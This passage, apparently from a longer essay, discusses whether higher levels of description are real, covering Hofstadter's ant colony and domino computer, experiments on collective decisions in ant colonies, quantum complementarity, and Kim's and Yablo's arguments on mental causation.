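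Researchers can investigate whether a particular habit of a colony has such a history. Deborah Gordon (2013), in *The rewards of restraint in the collective regulation of foraging by harvester ant colonies*, drew on a long-running census of colonies in the Arizona desert. Ants lose water while foraging, and some colonies foraged less on dry days while others carried on. The colonies that cut back produced more offspring colonies, and offspring colonies tended to forage on the same days as their parents. This is strong evidence that selection acts on how a colony as a whole responds to drought, since no single ant can cut back a colony's foraging.

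On a selected-effects account, the evolutionary explanation is what makes a claim about purpose true, so it does not support the Anteater's inference that purpose is superfluous. He could accept the account and say that it still describes only births, deaths and molecules, and he would be right that it adds no new force to physics. But his film would show signals acquiring their purposes, so he would need some other reason to call those purposes unreal.

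If a duplicate of a harvester ant colony came together by chance, with every ant in the same state and place, it would behave exactly like the original. But by the selected-effects test its teams would have no function, because they have no history. Purpose in this sense therefore does not supervene on the present physical state of the colony and its surroundings, though it may supervene on that state together with the past. Some philosophers think this absurd and prefer to define a part's function by what it now contributes to the system. That definition gives the duplicate's teams functions, but it makes it harder to explain why bubbles in a boiling kettle have none, since they help mix the water.

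Having a function is also much less than having a goal in the intentional sense. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it does not want to pump it. So the reply to the Anteater restores purpose to the colony's teams without giving the colony beliefs or desires. Hofstadter needs more than this for a colony that can talk.

### From signals to symbols

Hofstadter gets purposeful behaviour from purposeless parts by adding levels. Signals join into larger teams whose members are themselves teams, and at the top are what he calls symbols, the units that carry meaning. The Anteater compares the lower teams to letters, which mean nothing on their own, and the symbols to words, which have meaning. However, a printed word is passive and needs a reader, while a symbol in the colony can set off other symbols.

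The Anteater uses his own arrival as an example of meaning. When he comes near, the ants smell him, panic and run about quite differently from before. The caste distribution changes, and the new distribution reflects his presence. He describes this as adding a piece of knowledge to the colony. Achilles asks how a distribution of ants could be a piece of knowledge, and the Anteater replies that Achilles will never see it if he keeps thinking about single ants.

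That answer is inadequate, because many things reflect their surroundings without knowing about them. The width of a tree's rings, for example, reflects past rainfall. The colony would come closer to knowing about the anteater if the change also affected what the colony did next in a way that suited an anteater's arrival, and if the colony could get it wrong. A harmless visitor who smelled of anteater would cause the same panic, and we could call this a mistake if the panic's function is to respond to anteaters. Tree rings cannot be mistaken about the rain because they have no such function.

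Prospect's *What it's like to be an ant* (2021) reports a claim that ant colonies made a collective perceptual error. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see a triangle whose corners lie on three notched discs, although its sides are not drawn. Ants given slices of honeydew melon in the same arrangement walked in single file along the missing edges. The researchers attributed the illusion to the swarm rather than to any one ant. But straight trails are also an efficient way to connect three patches of food, so the ants could have traced a triangle without misperceiving anything.

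Nenu (2022), in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind*, sets out Hofstadter's evolutionary argument for symbols in brains. Animals that are bad at telling food, predators and mates apart are less likely to survive and reproduce, so successful species should have brain structures that correspond to such categories. Hofstadter takes each symbol to be a bundle of neurons that fire together in a specific pattern, and says little about its physical form. The argument gives a good reason to expect some structures of this kind, but it doesn't show that they are discrete units like words. Nenu notes that Hofstadter himself allows them to overlap and to be active in varying degrees. The argument also doesn't explain a self-symbol, which Hofstadter approaches through Gödel's work.

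### The argument in steps

Davis complains that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains "more illustrations and metaphors" than argued conclusions. The two are especially easy to confuse in a dialogue, so it helps to write the argument out.

1. Ants respond only to cues near them, and no ant has a plan for the colony.
2. Ants that respond in this way form teams, which last only above a threshold size.
3. The caste distribution steers these teams so that they break up where the colony can use their members.
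4. A colony with a random caste distribution would soon die.
5. Teams combine into higher teams, and the highest of these change in step with the outside world.
6. A colony organised in this way has states with meaning, which a description of single ants leaves out.
7. Therefore the same behaviour can be purposeless when we describe the ants and purposeful when we describe the colony.

Hofstadter supports his claim about the steering of teams with a mechanism that would produce it, and he argues that the caste distribution matters by asking what would happen without it. He presents the local cues and the threshold as facts about ants, and later experiments largely support them. He only illustrates the layers of teams and their match with the world. The panic over the Anteater is an example of one simple match, and the conversations with Aunt Hillary are an example of a much richer one that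 no real colony has shown.

The sixth step is the weakest. The Crab asserts it after getting agreement only on the fourth, and a rearrangement can be fatal without involving meaning. Shuffling the parts of a car engine would also stop it working. The selected-effects account can fill part of this gap, because it supplies functions and therefore makes mistakes possible. But Hofstadter does not use it, and the character who brings up evolution does so to argue the opposite.

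### "Mu" and the two kinds of causality

The dialogue's title refers to a fugue that the characters listen to as they talk. They also look at a picture of the word MU in large letters. These letters are made up of the words HOLISM and REDUCTIONISM, and the letters of each of those words are made up of small copies of the other. The characters quarrel over what the picture shows because they are looking at letters of different sizes.

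"Mu" is a Zen reply that rejects a question instead of answering it. Here the question is whether to understand the world through holism or reductionism, and "mu" rejects the assumption that we must choose. The Anteater, a convinced reductionist, says "mu" is as silly as a cow's moo.

The reply works well against someone who thinks that a true description of the ants makes a description of the colony false. Both can be true of one nest, just as both readings can be true of one picture. The reply does much less to settle the dispute between the Crab and the Anteater, who already agree that one can describe the colony either way. They disagree about whether the higher-level description explains anything more, and that question contains no false assumption to reject by answering "mu".

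Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) reprinted the dialogue in *The Mind's I* with a commentary. They describe reductionism as upward causality, from the parts to the whole, and holism as downward causality, from the whole to the parts. They also distinguish explanations by time. Predictionism, or upstream causality, explains an event by what came before it, while goalism, or downstream causality, explains it by what it leads to. They call reductionism combined with predictionism "mechanism", and holism combined with goalism "soulism".

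The names reflect a real tendency. People who explain a woman's walk to the tap by her neurons usually start from earlier events, and people who explain it by the whole person usually mention the water she was going to get. But both kinds of explanation sometimes refer to earlier events and sometimes to a goal.

| | In terms of what came before | In terms of what it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining by the parts | An ant stops because of the scents around her | A forager turns homeward to bring food to the nest |
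| Explaining by the whole | The pressure of a gas rises because someone heated it | A team breaks up to relieve a shortage of nurses |

The gas is the awkward case for soulism, since its pressure belongs to the whole but has nothing to do with goals.

Downstream causality also sounds stranger than it needs to, because a goal can explain behaviour without causing it from the future. A thirsty person may set out for a tap that turns out to be dry, and a drink she never gets cannot have caused her to go. She goes because she wants a drink and believes the tap will provide one. In the ants' case, the explanation is the results of earlier teams, which also come before the behaviour they explain.

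The essay *Nonreductive Physicalism Oxymoron* proposes understanding downward causality as a set of "context-sensitive constraints" that a system's overall character imposes, and applies this to an ant colony. On this reading, the caste distribution determines which ants a team will meet, without pushing any ant, and each meeting then has its ordinary effect. Few reductionists would object to this, though some would ask why it should be called downward.

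The commentary also includes the remark that "mind is a pattern perceived by a mind". If so, whether Aunt Hillary has a mind depends partly on whether someone can read her trails. The Anteater says he can, but a sceptic would want to know whether a second anteater, working independently, would read the same conversation in them.

### How real colonies choose and solve problems

Biologists took seriously the idea that a colony is a single agent long before Hofstadter. Prospect recounts that the entomologist William Morton Wheeler wrote in 1911 that a colony "behaves as a unitary whole, maintaining its identity in space", and thought it best to regard each colony as an organism. More recent experiments test whether a colony can do things that its members cannot.

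Some of the best evidence comes from rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, whose colonies often have no more than a few hundred workers and live in narrow cracks. When researchers destroy a nest in the laboratory, scouts look for a new one. A scout who finds an acceptable site returns and leads one nestmate to it, a slow process called a tandem run. She waits longer to do this if the site is poor, so good sites collect visitors faster. Pratt, Mallon and colleagues (2002), in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making*, found that once a site holds a quorum, on the order of ten ants, the scouts start carrying nestmates instead of leading them, which is about three times as fast and commits the colony to the site.

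A scout at the site can judge whether there is a quorum from how often she bumps into other ants, so this final step relies on local cues, as Hofstadter's Anteater would expect. The colony can also compare sites without any ant doing so. In *A simple threshold rule is sufficient to explain sophisticated collective decision-making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) showed that a colony can choose the better of two nests if each ant accepts any site above a personal standard and otherwise keeps searching.

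Colonies also adjust the quorum to their circumstances. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003), in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, found that colonies in harsh conditions used a smaller quorum, moved sooner and chose the worse nest more often. A person who had to find shelter in a storm might sensibly do the same. This is fairly rich goal-directed behaviour, since the colony reaches a good nest from many starting points and gives up some quality when delay becomes more harmful.

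Colonies can also outperform single ants at the same task. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, gave single ants and whole colonies either two or eight nests to choose from, half of them good and half poor. Single ants coped with two but chose poor nests much more often when there were eight, while colonies did well with both. In a colony, each scout visits only a few nests, so no ant has to assess all eight.

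A colony's advantage over a single ant depends on how hard the task is. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult but not when it is easy* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) compared single ants and colonies at telling a darker nest from a brighter one. Recruitment amplifies small differences, which helps when the nests are nearly alike. But it also amplifies early mistakes, and a single ant does better when the difference is obvious.

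In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave longhorn crazy ants and people the same puzzle at different scales. Both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits, which required the right sequence of turns. The ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about eighty. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in larger groups of up to 26. Some human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their faces.

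People solved the puzzle more efficiently than ants on average, because they could grasp its overall shape. But large groups of ants did better than small ones, while groups of people who could not communicate did worse than people working alone. The silent groups tended to settle on the most obvious move, which often led to a dead end. In the large ant groups, so many ants pulled together that when the load hit a wall, it kept moving in the same direction, slid along the wall and reached the opening. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory held in the ordered state of the group. No ant remembered the route for the others, and of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to the Anteater's claim that a colony can know something that its ants do not.

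The parts in this example, however, have a purpose of their own, since every ant that takes hold of the load is trying to bring what she takes for food back to the nest. Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015), in *Ant groups optimally balance individuality and conformity to coordinate collective transport*, found that groups of the same species rely on newcomers who know the way. An ant who has just joined steers the load towards home for some seconds, then loses her bearings and pulls with the rest. Single ants already aim to reach the nest, and the group adds the strength and persistence to get there. Neurons fit Hofstadter's description of purposeless parts better than ants do, since individual neurons don't look for food.

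## An electron: does the wave–particle analogy hold?

Physicists need to describe an electron as a particle in some experiments and as a wave in others. Several writers treat this as a model for the mechanistic and intentional descriptions of a person or an animal. They suggest that if physicists need two descriptions of one electron, we should not worry that an ant colony looks purposeless in one description and purposeful in another. Whether the comparison helps depends on why physicists need both descriptions.

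### One electron at a time

In the double-slit experiment, a source fires electrons at a barrier with two narrow slits, and a screen behind the barrier records where they land. Each electron leaves a single small dot, as a particle would. The dots form a broad smear when only one slit is open, but stripes with almost empty gaps between them when both are open. In parts of those gaps, more electrons land when either slit is open alone than when both are.

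Waves behave this way. Where two crests meet, they reinforce each other, and where a crest meets a trough, they cancel. Physicists call this interference. In quantum theory, each route to a point on the screen contributes an amplitude, a number that can be positive or negative (and in general complex). The chance that an electron arrives there is proportional to the square of the size of their sum. If each of two routes contributes an amplitude of size 1, this gives (1 + 1)² = 4 where the amplitudes have the same sign and (1 − 1)² = 0 where they have opposite signs. If each electron took only one route, we would add the separate chances and get 1² + 1² = 2 everywhere, with no stripes.

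Electrons form an interference pattern even when there is almost never more than one in the apparatus at a time. Akira Tonomura and colleagues at Hitachi showed this in 1989, using a charged wire instead of slits to create the two routes. The first dots seemed to fall at random, but after tens of thousands of electrons the stripes were plain. The electrons could not have been interfering with each other, so the wave is not a crowd of electrons, unlike a wave in the sea, which involves many water molecules.

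### The price of knowing the path

If we add a detector that reliably records which slit each electron went through, the stripes disappear. A less reliable detector only weakens them. The trade-off is

D² + V² ≤ 1,

where V measures how clear the stripes are and D how much the detector reveals about the path.

The visibility V is the difference between the numbers of electrons arriving at the brightest and darkest places, divided by the sum of those numbers. The distinguishability D measures how well the detector's record reveals which path an electron took. Someone who makes the best use of the record will guess the path correctly in a fraction (1 + D)/2 of cases, so D = 0 means pure guesswork and D = 1 means certainty.

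The formula follows from the way amplitudes add. The detector ends up in one of two states, depending on the path. Let c be the overlap between those states, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. The detector multiplies the interference part of the pattern by c, so the chance of arrival now varies between 2 + 2c and 2 − 2c, and V = c. Quantum theory limits how well any measurement can tell two overlapping states apart, and this limit gives D = √(1 − c²). So D² + V² = 1, and noise in the beam or the detector can only lower the total. Gregg Jaeger, Abner Shimony and Lev Vaidman derived the relation in 1995, and Berthold-Georg Englert derived it independently in 1996.

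| D | Correct guesses about the path | Highest possible V | Electrons at the brightest and darkest places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | The darkest places get none |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.8 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.6 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | Equal |

Someone can therefore know the path fairly well and still see strong stripes. Only complete knowledge of the path rules out interference altogether.

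The stripes vanish because a record of the electron's path exists, whether or not anyone reads it. A detector can also knock the electron off course, and popular accounts often give this as the reason. MacFarlane's *Complementarity & Reality* gives roughly this explanation, with a photon that hits an electron and deflects it. But the stripes can vanish without such a collision. In 1998 Stephan Dürr, Thomas Nonn and Gerhard Rempe recorded the paths of atoms in the atoms' own internal states, and the push this gave the atoms was far too small to account for the loss of the stripes.

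### Bohr's principle

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr introduced complementarity in 1927. According to Iranzo Ribera's summary in *The Status of Bohr's Complementarity Today* (2017), two descriptions are complementary if they exclude each other but are equally necessary to explain the phenomena. The wave and particle descriptions are one such pair. Another pair is a description that locates a process in space and time and one that traces its causes.

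Bohr's argument starts from the discovery that energy comes in minimum amounts. For light of frequency f, the amount is E = hf, where h is a very small constant that the physicist Max Planck introduced in 1900. In earlier physics, an observer could in principle make the effect of a measurement as small as she liked and then ignore it. Bohr held that this is impossible for atoms, so a description of what happens to an electron has to include the apparatus. Fully revealing the electron's path and producing clear stripes require different apparatus, so the particle and wave descriptions don't contradict each other, because they never apply in full to the same experiment.

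Massin (2006), in *Complementarity cannot resolve the emergence–reduction debate*, separates two requirements in this idea. Incompatibility requires that the conditions in which one property appears exclude the conditions in which the other does. Completeness requires that there be nothing to know about the thing apart from its complementary properties.

Physicists still disagree about Bohr's interpretation. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, an electron is always a particle that goes through one slit, guided by a wave. This theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, including the trade-off D² + V² ≤ 1, so the trade-off is better supported than the claim that an electron has no path until someone measures it.

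### Bohr and MacKay on life and choice

Bohr soon took the idea beyond physics. In "Light and Life", a 1932 lecture to a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen, he argued that a biologist who tried to find out what every atom in an animal was doing would have to interfere so much that the animal would die. A full atomic description and a description of the animal as alive would then require incompatible experiments. He proposed that biologists should treat life as a basic fact, much as physicists treat Planck's constant, and he thought this left room in biology for the concept of purpose.

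The young physicist Max Delbrück heard the lecture and turned to biology, partly because he hoped to find a paradox like those of atomic physics. He and his successors helped found molecular biology, but they did not find the paradox. Genes turned out to be molecules that chemists could take out of cells and study. By the time Bohr lectured on the subject again in 1962, he had largely given up the idea that life sets a limit to physical explanation.

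Iranzo Ribera points out that Bohr also discussed complementarity in psychology and anthropology, and argues that he was recommending a general attitude to knowledge rather than, strictly speaking, "applying" a physical principle. On this reading, extending complementarity to these fields is easier to defend, but the success of quantum theory lends the extension little support.

The British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay made an argument that does not depend on quantum theory. In "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960), he compared an agent's account of a decision with an observer's account of the agent's brain. Suppose a woman's brain is deterministic, and a scientist who knows its exact state predicts that she will order tea. The prediction comes true if the scientist keeps quiet, but if the woman hears and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the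 scientist used to make the prediction.

The scientist could try to find a prediction that takes into account the effect of her believing it. If she always does the opposite of what she expects to do, no such prediction exists. If she is suggestible, either "tea" or "coffee" would come true once she believed it. MacKay argued that even when such a prediction exists, she would not be mistaken to reject it, because the calculation assumes that she accepts it. She is therefore not obliged to believe any complete prediction of her choice, although everyone else may be.

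MacKay was right that the two standpoints differ, but the difference is smaller than it may seem. A scientist who doesn't reveal the predictions can still be right every time, so the argument does not show that the woman could have chosen otherwise. The argument also has little to do with minds. A machine that lights a green lamp when someone types "red", and a red lamp when someone types "green", falsifies every prediction it receives, yet an onlooker can easily predict which lamp it will light.

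### Harré and Wilczek on the sciences

The philosopher Rom Harré extended complementarity to the relations between the sciences in *Resolving the Emergence-Reduction Debate* (2006). He was concerned that terms from different sciences often cannot be combined in statements about one subject, which threatens to leave us with "island" discourses. He combined Bohr's idea with the psychologist James Gibson's notion of an affordance, which is something that surroundings offer an animal. Water affords walking to a water bug and swimming to a person. In Massin's account of Harré's view, an organism likewise affords anatomical properties in a laboratory and patterns of behaviour in the wild. Asking whether the behaviour reduces to the anatomy would then be as misguided as trying to reduce the colour of a bell in moonlight to the sound it makes when struck.

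Harré claimed that this removes the puzzle of how separate notes can become a melody to a listener, but he found the relations between mind and body, and between biology and chemistry, more difficult.

In Scientific American's *The Mind-Expanding Power of Complementarity*, the physicist Frank Wilczek describes reductionism and holism as complementary. He objects to the view that a description in terms of elementary parts is ideal and every other description a compromise. He compares knowledge that is available only "in principle" to the gold dissolved in the oceans, which nobody can spend. This is a good argument for using higher-level descriptions, but it does not show that they contain anything the lower-level one lacks, because dissolved gold is the same metal as the gold in a bar.

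In *Complementarity*, an interview from Why Are We Here, Wilczek applies the idea to free will. Physics describes the brain as a noisy but nearly deterministic system, while law and ordinary dealings with people require the concept of free choice. He regards both descriptions as valid, but says that trying to apply both at once can produce contradictions. He also denies that higher levels influence particle physics, and says that no amount of thinking will change how protons collide in an accelerator. His position is therefore not strong emergence, although he speaks generously about ideas and persons.

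Wilczek supports the comparison by noting that many different chemical patterns can correspond to one thought, while slightly different patterns can correspond to very different thoughts. But two descriptions can be related in a complicated way without excluding each other. A compressed image file has a complicated relation to its picture, and a few wrong bits can ruin the picture, yet a person can inspect both side by side.

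### What Hofstadter takes from quantum physics

Hofstadter discusses quantum physics in *The Mind's I*, in his reflections on *Rediscovering the Mind*, an essay by the biophysicist Harold Morowitz (1980). Morowitz describes a circle of explanation in which psychologists explain the mind by the nervous system, biologists explain the nervous system by atoms, and quantum physicists, on the view he reports, cannot describe atoms without mentioning the mind of an observer. The last step is the weakest, because in the slit experiment a record of the electron's path removes the stripes even if nobody reads it, and interpretations such as Bohm's give consciousness no special role.

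Hofstadter finds the circle attractive but says that it "in many ways opposes" one of the book's themes, that the mind can in principle be modeled computationally without relying on quantum mechanics. He explains the problem of measurement with an imaginary tap whose water is always either fully hot or fully cold when someone touches it. Until then, the water is in a superposition, a combination of both states. He adds that a stream in a superposition would behave differently from one that was already either hot or cold, because the two alternatives interfere. As a metaphor, he suggests that a novelist considering several ways to continue a story keeps the characters in a kind of mental superposition.

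These reflections do not compare wave and particle with whole and parts. In their commentary on the ant dialogue, Hofstadter and Dennett contrast holism with reductionism by the direction of causality. The theme that Hofstadter defends against Morowitz even counts against the quantum comparison. If an ordinary computer could have a mind, an engineer could pause it, copy every bit in its memory and then let it run on undisturbed. We might still need to describe its beliefs and aims, but not because examining its parts would destroy those beliefs and aims.

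### Testing the analogy on the colony

The comparison with an electron fits in some ways. Each description of a colony answers questions that the other leaves open in practice. Explaining why an ant turned left requires knowing what she smelled, while explaining why nurses keep arriving in a chamber with hungry larvae requires knowing the caste distribution. The better description depends on the question, just as a physicist uses waves to work out the spacing of the stripes and particles to say where a dot appeared. The electron example also shows that two descriptions that sound contradictory may both be correct.

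However, an electron's wave is not made up of particles in the way that a colony is made up of ants. Tonomura's experiment makes it hard to match the wave with the colony and the particles with the ants, because the wave description applies even to a single electron, while a caste distribution requires more than one ant.

A single experiment can also provide evidence for both descriptions of a colony. A camera above a glass-topped nest can follow every ant, and an observer can use the same film to count the nurses in each chamber. Better information about the ants gives better information about the colony, because anyone who knows each ant's location and type can work out the caste distribution by counting. The colony has no trade-off like D² + V² ≤ 1 in the slit experiment, where better information about the path makes the stripes fainter.

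People find it hard to attend to both levels at once. Hofstadter's Anteater switches between them, as do people looking at the MU picture. But this is a limit on attention, which two observers could overcome by sharing the work. The same applies when MacFarlane extends complementarity to physical make-up and function. One example is a banknote, and a cashier can feel the paper and read the value at the same time. If "complementary" means only that we need both descriptions, it means much less than it did for Bohr.

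Bohr's dying animal would be a better match for the electron, because there the experiment prevents us from obtaining both descriptions at once. But how much a biologist can observe without killing the animal depends on the available instruments. In 2016 Jeffrey Nguyen and colleagues at Princeton recorded the activity of many individual neurons in the head of a small worm, *C. elegans*, as it crawled freely, so they could observe the cells and the behaviour together. This does not refute Bohr's claim about a complete atomic description, because neurons are far larger than atoms, but biologists' mechanistic explanations rarely need such a description.

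Quantum theory also describes both wave and particle in a single formalism. Wilczek explains in Scientific American that a particle's wave function, the mathematical object that contains its amplitudes, yields predictions about position when processed one way and about velocity when processed another. The two procedures are mathematically incompatible, so complementarity is a theorem within quantum theory. For the slit experiment, the single number c fixes both D and V. Nobody has a comparable formalism for deriving both a person's neural activity and their beliefs, let alone a proof that the two derivations would conflict.

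Physicists have a theory of gases that covers both levels, and they use it to derive the pressure from the molecules. They don't have to stop measuring one to measure the other. The electron analogy therefore supports the modest claim that both descriptions can be true. It gives no reason to think that an intentional description explains more than a complete mechanistic one would, or that the higher level causes anything.

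### Massin's objection

Massin raises a deeper problem, which applies even if two sciences do require incompatible conditions. Harré's organism shows its anatomy in the laboratory and its behaviour in the wild, so we need some way to know that it is the same organism in both. The obvious evidence is that it has the same shape, or that someone followed it from one place to the other. But then we know something about the animal that does not depend on either setting, which the completeness requirement rules out.

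If we keep the requirement, we have no reason to pair these two sets of properties rather than any others. Massin illustrates this with the "rumblue", an invented thing that is blue when observed in a sunny sky and rumbles when observed in an underground railway. Nobody observes both properties in the same conditions, and there is nothing else to know about the thing. By Harré's standards, the blue and the rumble would be complementary properties of one object.

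Affordances do not remove the difficulty, because we can still ask how we know that two affordances belong to one underlying power. Massin proposes giving up completeness and allowing some independent access to whatever the properties have in common. He argues that Bohr needs this too, since physicists use the wave function to decide whether measurements of position and momentum concern the same physical state. But we then have to say how the properties relate to their common basis, for example whether the red a surface shows reduces to the way it reflects light or emerges from it. Massin concludes that this revives the debate Harré hoped to avoid.

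He also doubts that the incompatibility requirement holds outside physics. A zoologist could in principle set up an X-ray machine on the plains and study the anatomy of gnus while they graze.

A defender of complementarity can give up completeness with little loss. Scientists have always tracked animals and people from one setting to another, and they can continue to do so even if the two vocabularies suit different conditions. Complementarity would then explain why the vocabularies remain separate, and another theory would explain how their subjects are related. MacKay's argument already has this form, since it works only because any change in what the woman believes involves a change in her brain. That is a relation between levels, close to supervenience. A defender who replies this way keeps complementarity but accepts Massin's main point.

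The defender can also deny that either description has to be the lower one. Massin himself allows that two incompatible properties may both depend on a third thing. The electron is such a case, since its wave-like and particle-like behaviour both depend on the wave function and neither is the basis of the other. Anyone who treats mind and body this way has to say what the third thing is. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza proposed a single substance with both mental and physical attributes, but he had no equation for it, as physicists have for the wave function. An ant colony needs no third thing, because its organisation depends on the ants and their surroundings.

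## A domino computer: does the higher level cause anything?

An ant colony's organisation depends on its ants, so one can ask whether the organisation causes anything the ants do not already cause. In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter takes up this kind of question with an imaginary computer made of dominoes. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so a row can carry one signal after another. Rows can branch, join and form loops, and with the right timing they can carry out a calculation. Hofstadter's network tests whether a number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself.

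To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up exactly 641 dominoes in a reserved stretch and tips the network's first domino. One loop checks whether 2 divides the number, another checks 3, and so on. Hofstadter leaves the details open, but a loop could count off the dominoes in equal groups and check for leftovers. Groups of seven, for example, use up 637 of the 641 and leave four. If a loop finds a divisor, it sends a signal down the "divisor stretch". If no loop finds one, a signal can run down a "prime stretch" instead.

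641 has no divisors except 1 and itself, so the dominoes in the divisor stretch stay up. An onlooker who doesn't know what the network is for points to one of them and asks why it never falls. We could answer that the domino before it never falls, or that 641 is prime. Hofstadter accepts both answers as correct, but he calls the first "myopic to the point of silliness" and suggests that primality may even be the only explanation.

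### What each answer predicts

Someone who knows about the neighbour can predict that flicking it would bring the next domino down, even though 641 is prime. By watching the neighbour, she will also be right when the network malfunctions. If the loop that checks for 7 jams, the network will treat 49 as prime, because 7 is the only divisor it could have found, and the divisor stretch will stay up when it should fall. Anyone who relies on the fact that 49 is not prime will wrongly expect it to fall.

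Knowing that a domino stayed up because its neighbour did doesn't help predict what will happen with a different number. Someone who knows that the network tests for primes can predict, without looking at any dominoes, that the divisor stretch will fall for 642 and stay up for 643. The same prediction works for a network with another layout, or for an electronic computer with a lamp in place of the divisor stretch. Primality therefore explains far more cases than the neighbouring domino does, though it is not the only explanation.

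Hofstadter makes a similar point about a driver stuck in a traffic jam who honks at the car in front. If that car vanished, the driver would gain only one car's length. Thousands of people having just left a baseball game up the road would explain why all the cars are stuck.

We need to be careful about calling the primality of 641 a higher-level cause, because the number has no location and could not have failed to be prime, so its primality is not an event in the network. Its primality can still explain something, as arithmetic does in the philosopher Marc Lange's example of a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23. The arithmetic rules out every equal division, but it doesn't cause her failure in the way that clumsiness might.

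The input stretch could have contained a different number of dominoes. Containing a prime number of them is a state of the network that supervenes on how the dominoes are arranged. This state is multiply realisable, since 643 dominoes would do as well as 641. It is a better candidate for a higher-level cause than the mathematical fact that 641 is prime, which could not have been otherwise.

### Who pushes whom around?

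Hofstadter took his question from the neurologist Roger Sperry. In "Mind, Brain, and Humanist Values", an essay from the 1960s that Hofstadter quotes, Sperry asks "who pushes whom around" among the causal forces in the skull. He places ideas near the top of the chain of command and holds that their causal power is as real as that of a molecule or a nerve impulse. He later compared the mind's control over neurons to the way a wheel rolling downhill carries its atoms along.

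The wheel illustrates downward causation, but it involves only ordinary physics. Gravity and the forces from nearby atoms determine how each atom moves. The wheel's roundness affects where an atom goes only because roundness is just where the other atoms are.

Hofstadter pictures the brain as a "careenium", a frictionless table covered with tiny magnetic marbles called simms. Simms that collide slowly can stick together in large clusters called simmballs, a pun on "symbols". The walls of the table bend slightly when something touches them from outside, which changes how the simms bounce and gradually moves the simmballs. Hofstadter stipulates that one simmball always responds to breezes, another to sharp blows, and so on. Someone who knew which simmball responds to what could read the simmballs as a record of events outside the table.

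Up close and at normal speed, the simms dart about and the simmballs look like fixed obstacles. If we step back and speed up the film, the simms blur into a grey background, and the simmballs seem to move and trigger one another according to what they stand for. Hofstadter asks who is pushing whom, and answers that "it all depends on what level you choose to focus on".

That answer doesn't address the question, because the causes that exist don't depend on the level we attend to, even if that level may determine which ones we notice. The careenium also can't show that a brain works this way, because Hofstadter assumes that clusters of marbles would behave like ideas.

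In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had made a different suggestion, that we sometimes say one event "causes" another because it is a translation of the other to a different level of description. This is an odd use of "causes", because an event cannot cause itself. When 641 dominoes topple, a prime number of dominoes topple, but these are two descriptions of one event. The event described at the higher level could still have the same effects as the one described at the lower level. If a woman's intention to reach for a glass is the same event as one in her neurons, then the intention moves her arm because the neural event does.

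### Kim's exclusion argument

Many philosophers reject that identity because an intention seems multiply realisable. They hold that mental states depend on physical states but aren't identical to them, a view called nonreductive physicalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes causal exclusion as the leading objection to this view. Jaegwon Kim's version runs roughly as follows.

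1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental states are distinct from physical states, although they supervene on them.
3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause, unless two causes each bring it about independently.
4. Bodily movements do not regularly have two independent causes.
5. Therefore mental states do not cause bodily movements.

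When the woman reaches for the glass, activity in her neurons is enough to make her arm move. If her intention is distinct from that activity, it either does nothing or is a second sufficient cause, like the second of two firing-squad bullets that hit a prisoner's heart at once. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if every deliberate movement had two sufficient causes, so Kim concludes that a distinct intention does nothing.

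The same reasoning applies to a domino in the prime stretch that falls when the network tests 641. The network's full starting arrangement, including the position and spring of every domino, is enough to make that domino fall. The fact that the input contains a prime number of dominoes is distinct from this arrangement, because other arrangements also have a prime number of dominoes in the input. So the fact that 641 is prime would seem to cause nothing.

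The cause that competes with primality in Kim's argument is the full starting arrangement of the dominoes, not the neighbouring domino. The neighbour falls or stays up later, as a step between the input and the result, and working through intermediate steps doesn't stop something from being a cause. Hofstadter's two answers therefore don't compete in the way the argument requires.

The exclusion argument still applies if thoughts cause only other thoughts, as simmballs seem to push only simmballs. Kistler divides Kim's argument into two parts, the first of which is that mental causation requires downward causation. One simmball can move another only if the simms that make up the second one move, and their movements already have sufficient causes in the collisions of other simms.

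The philosopher Ned Block objected that the argument would also rule out causation by ordinary objects. A domino supervenes on its atoms, so by the same reasoning its fall would cause nothing, and only fundamental particles would be causes. Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has. No single atom has the weight of a domino, and having that weight is the same as having parts of certain weights. The domino can therefore be a cause, because its higher-level property is identical to a fact about its parts. Kim was willing to treat beliefs and intentions as reducible in a similar way, though not the felt qualities of experience. His argument therefore counts only against the view that an intention is distinct from its physical basis.

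### Causes in proportion to their effects

Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* introduces the problem with a boy in Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine* who points at the eastern sky and thinks he is making the sun rise. The boy is wrong because the sunrise has causes of its own. But the movement of his finger also has sufficient physical causes, so by the same reasoning his decision to point does not cause that movement.

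Yablo replies that a decision is something like a part of the underlying brain state, though not a spatial part. Guzzling is a more specific kind of drinking, so if Socrates guzzled the hemlock, he also drank it, and in that sense the drinking is part of the guzzling. The guzzling was enough to kill him, but nobody would conclude that the drinking did not kill him, or that the two were independent causes of his death.

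We can still ask which of two such overlapping events is the better candidate for the cause. Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, so it should include enough to bring the effect about but nothing unnecessary. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) gives his example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. If we say that she pecked because it was scarlet, we leave out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

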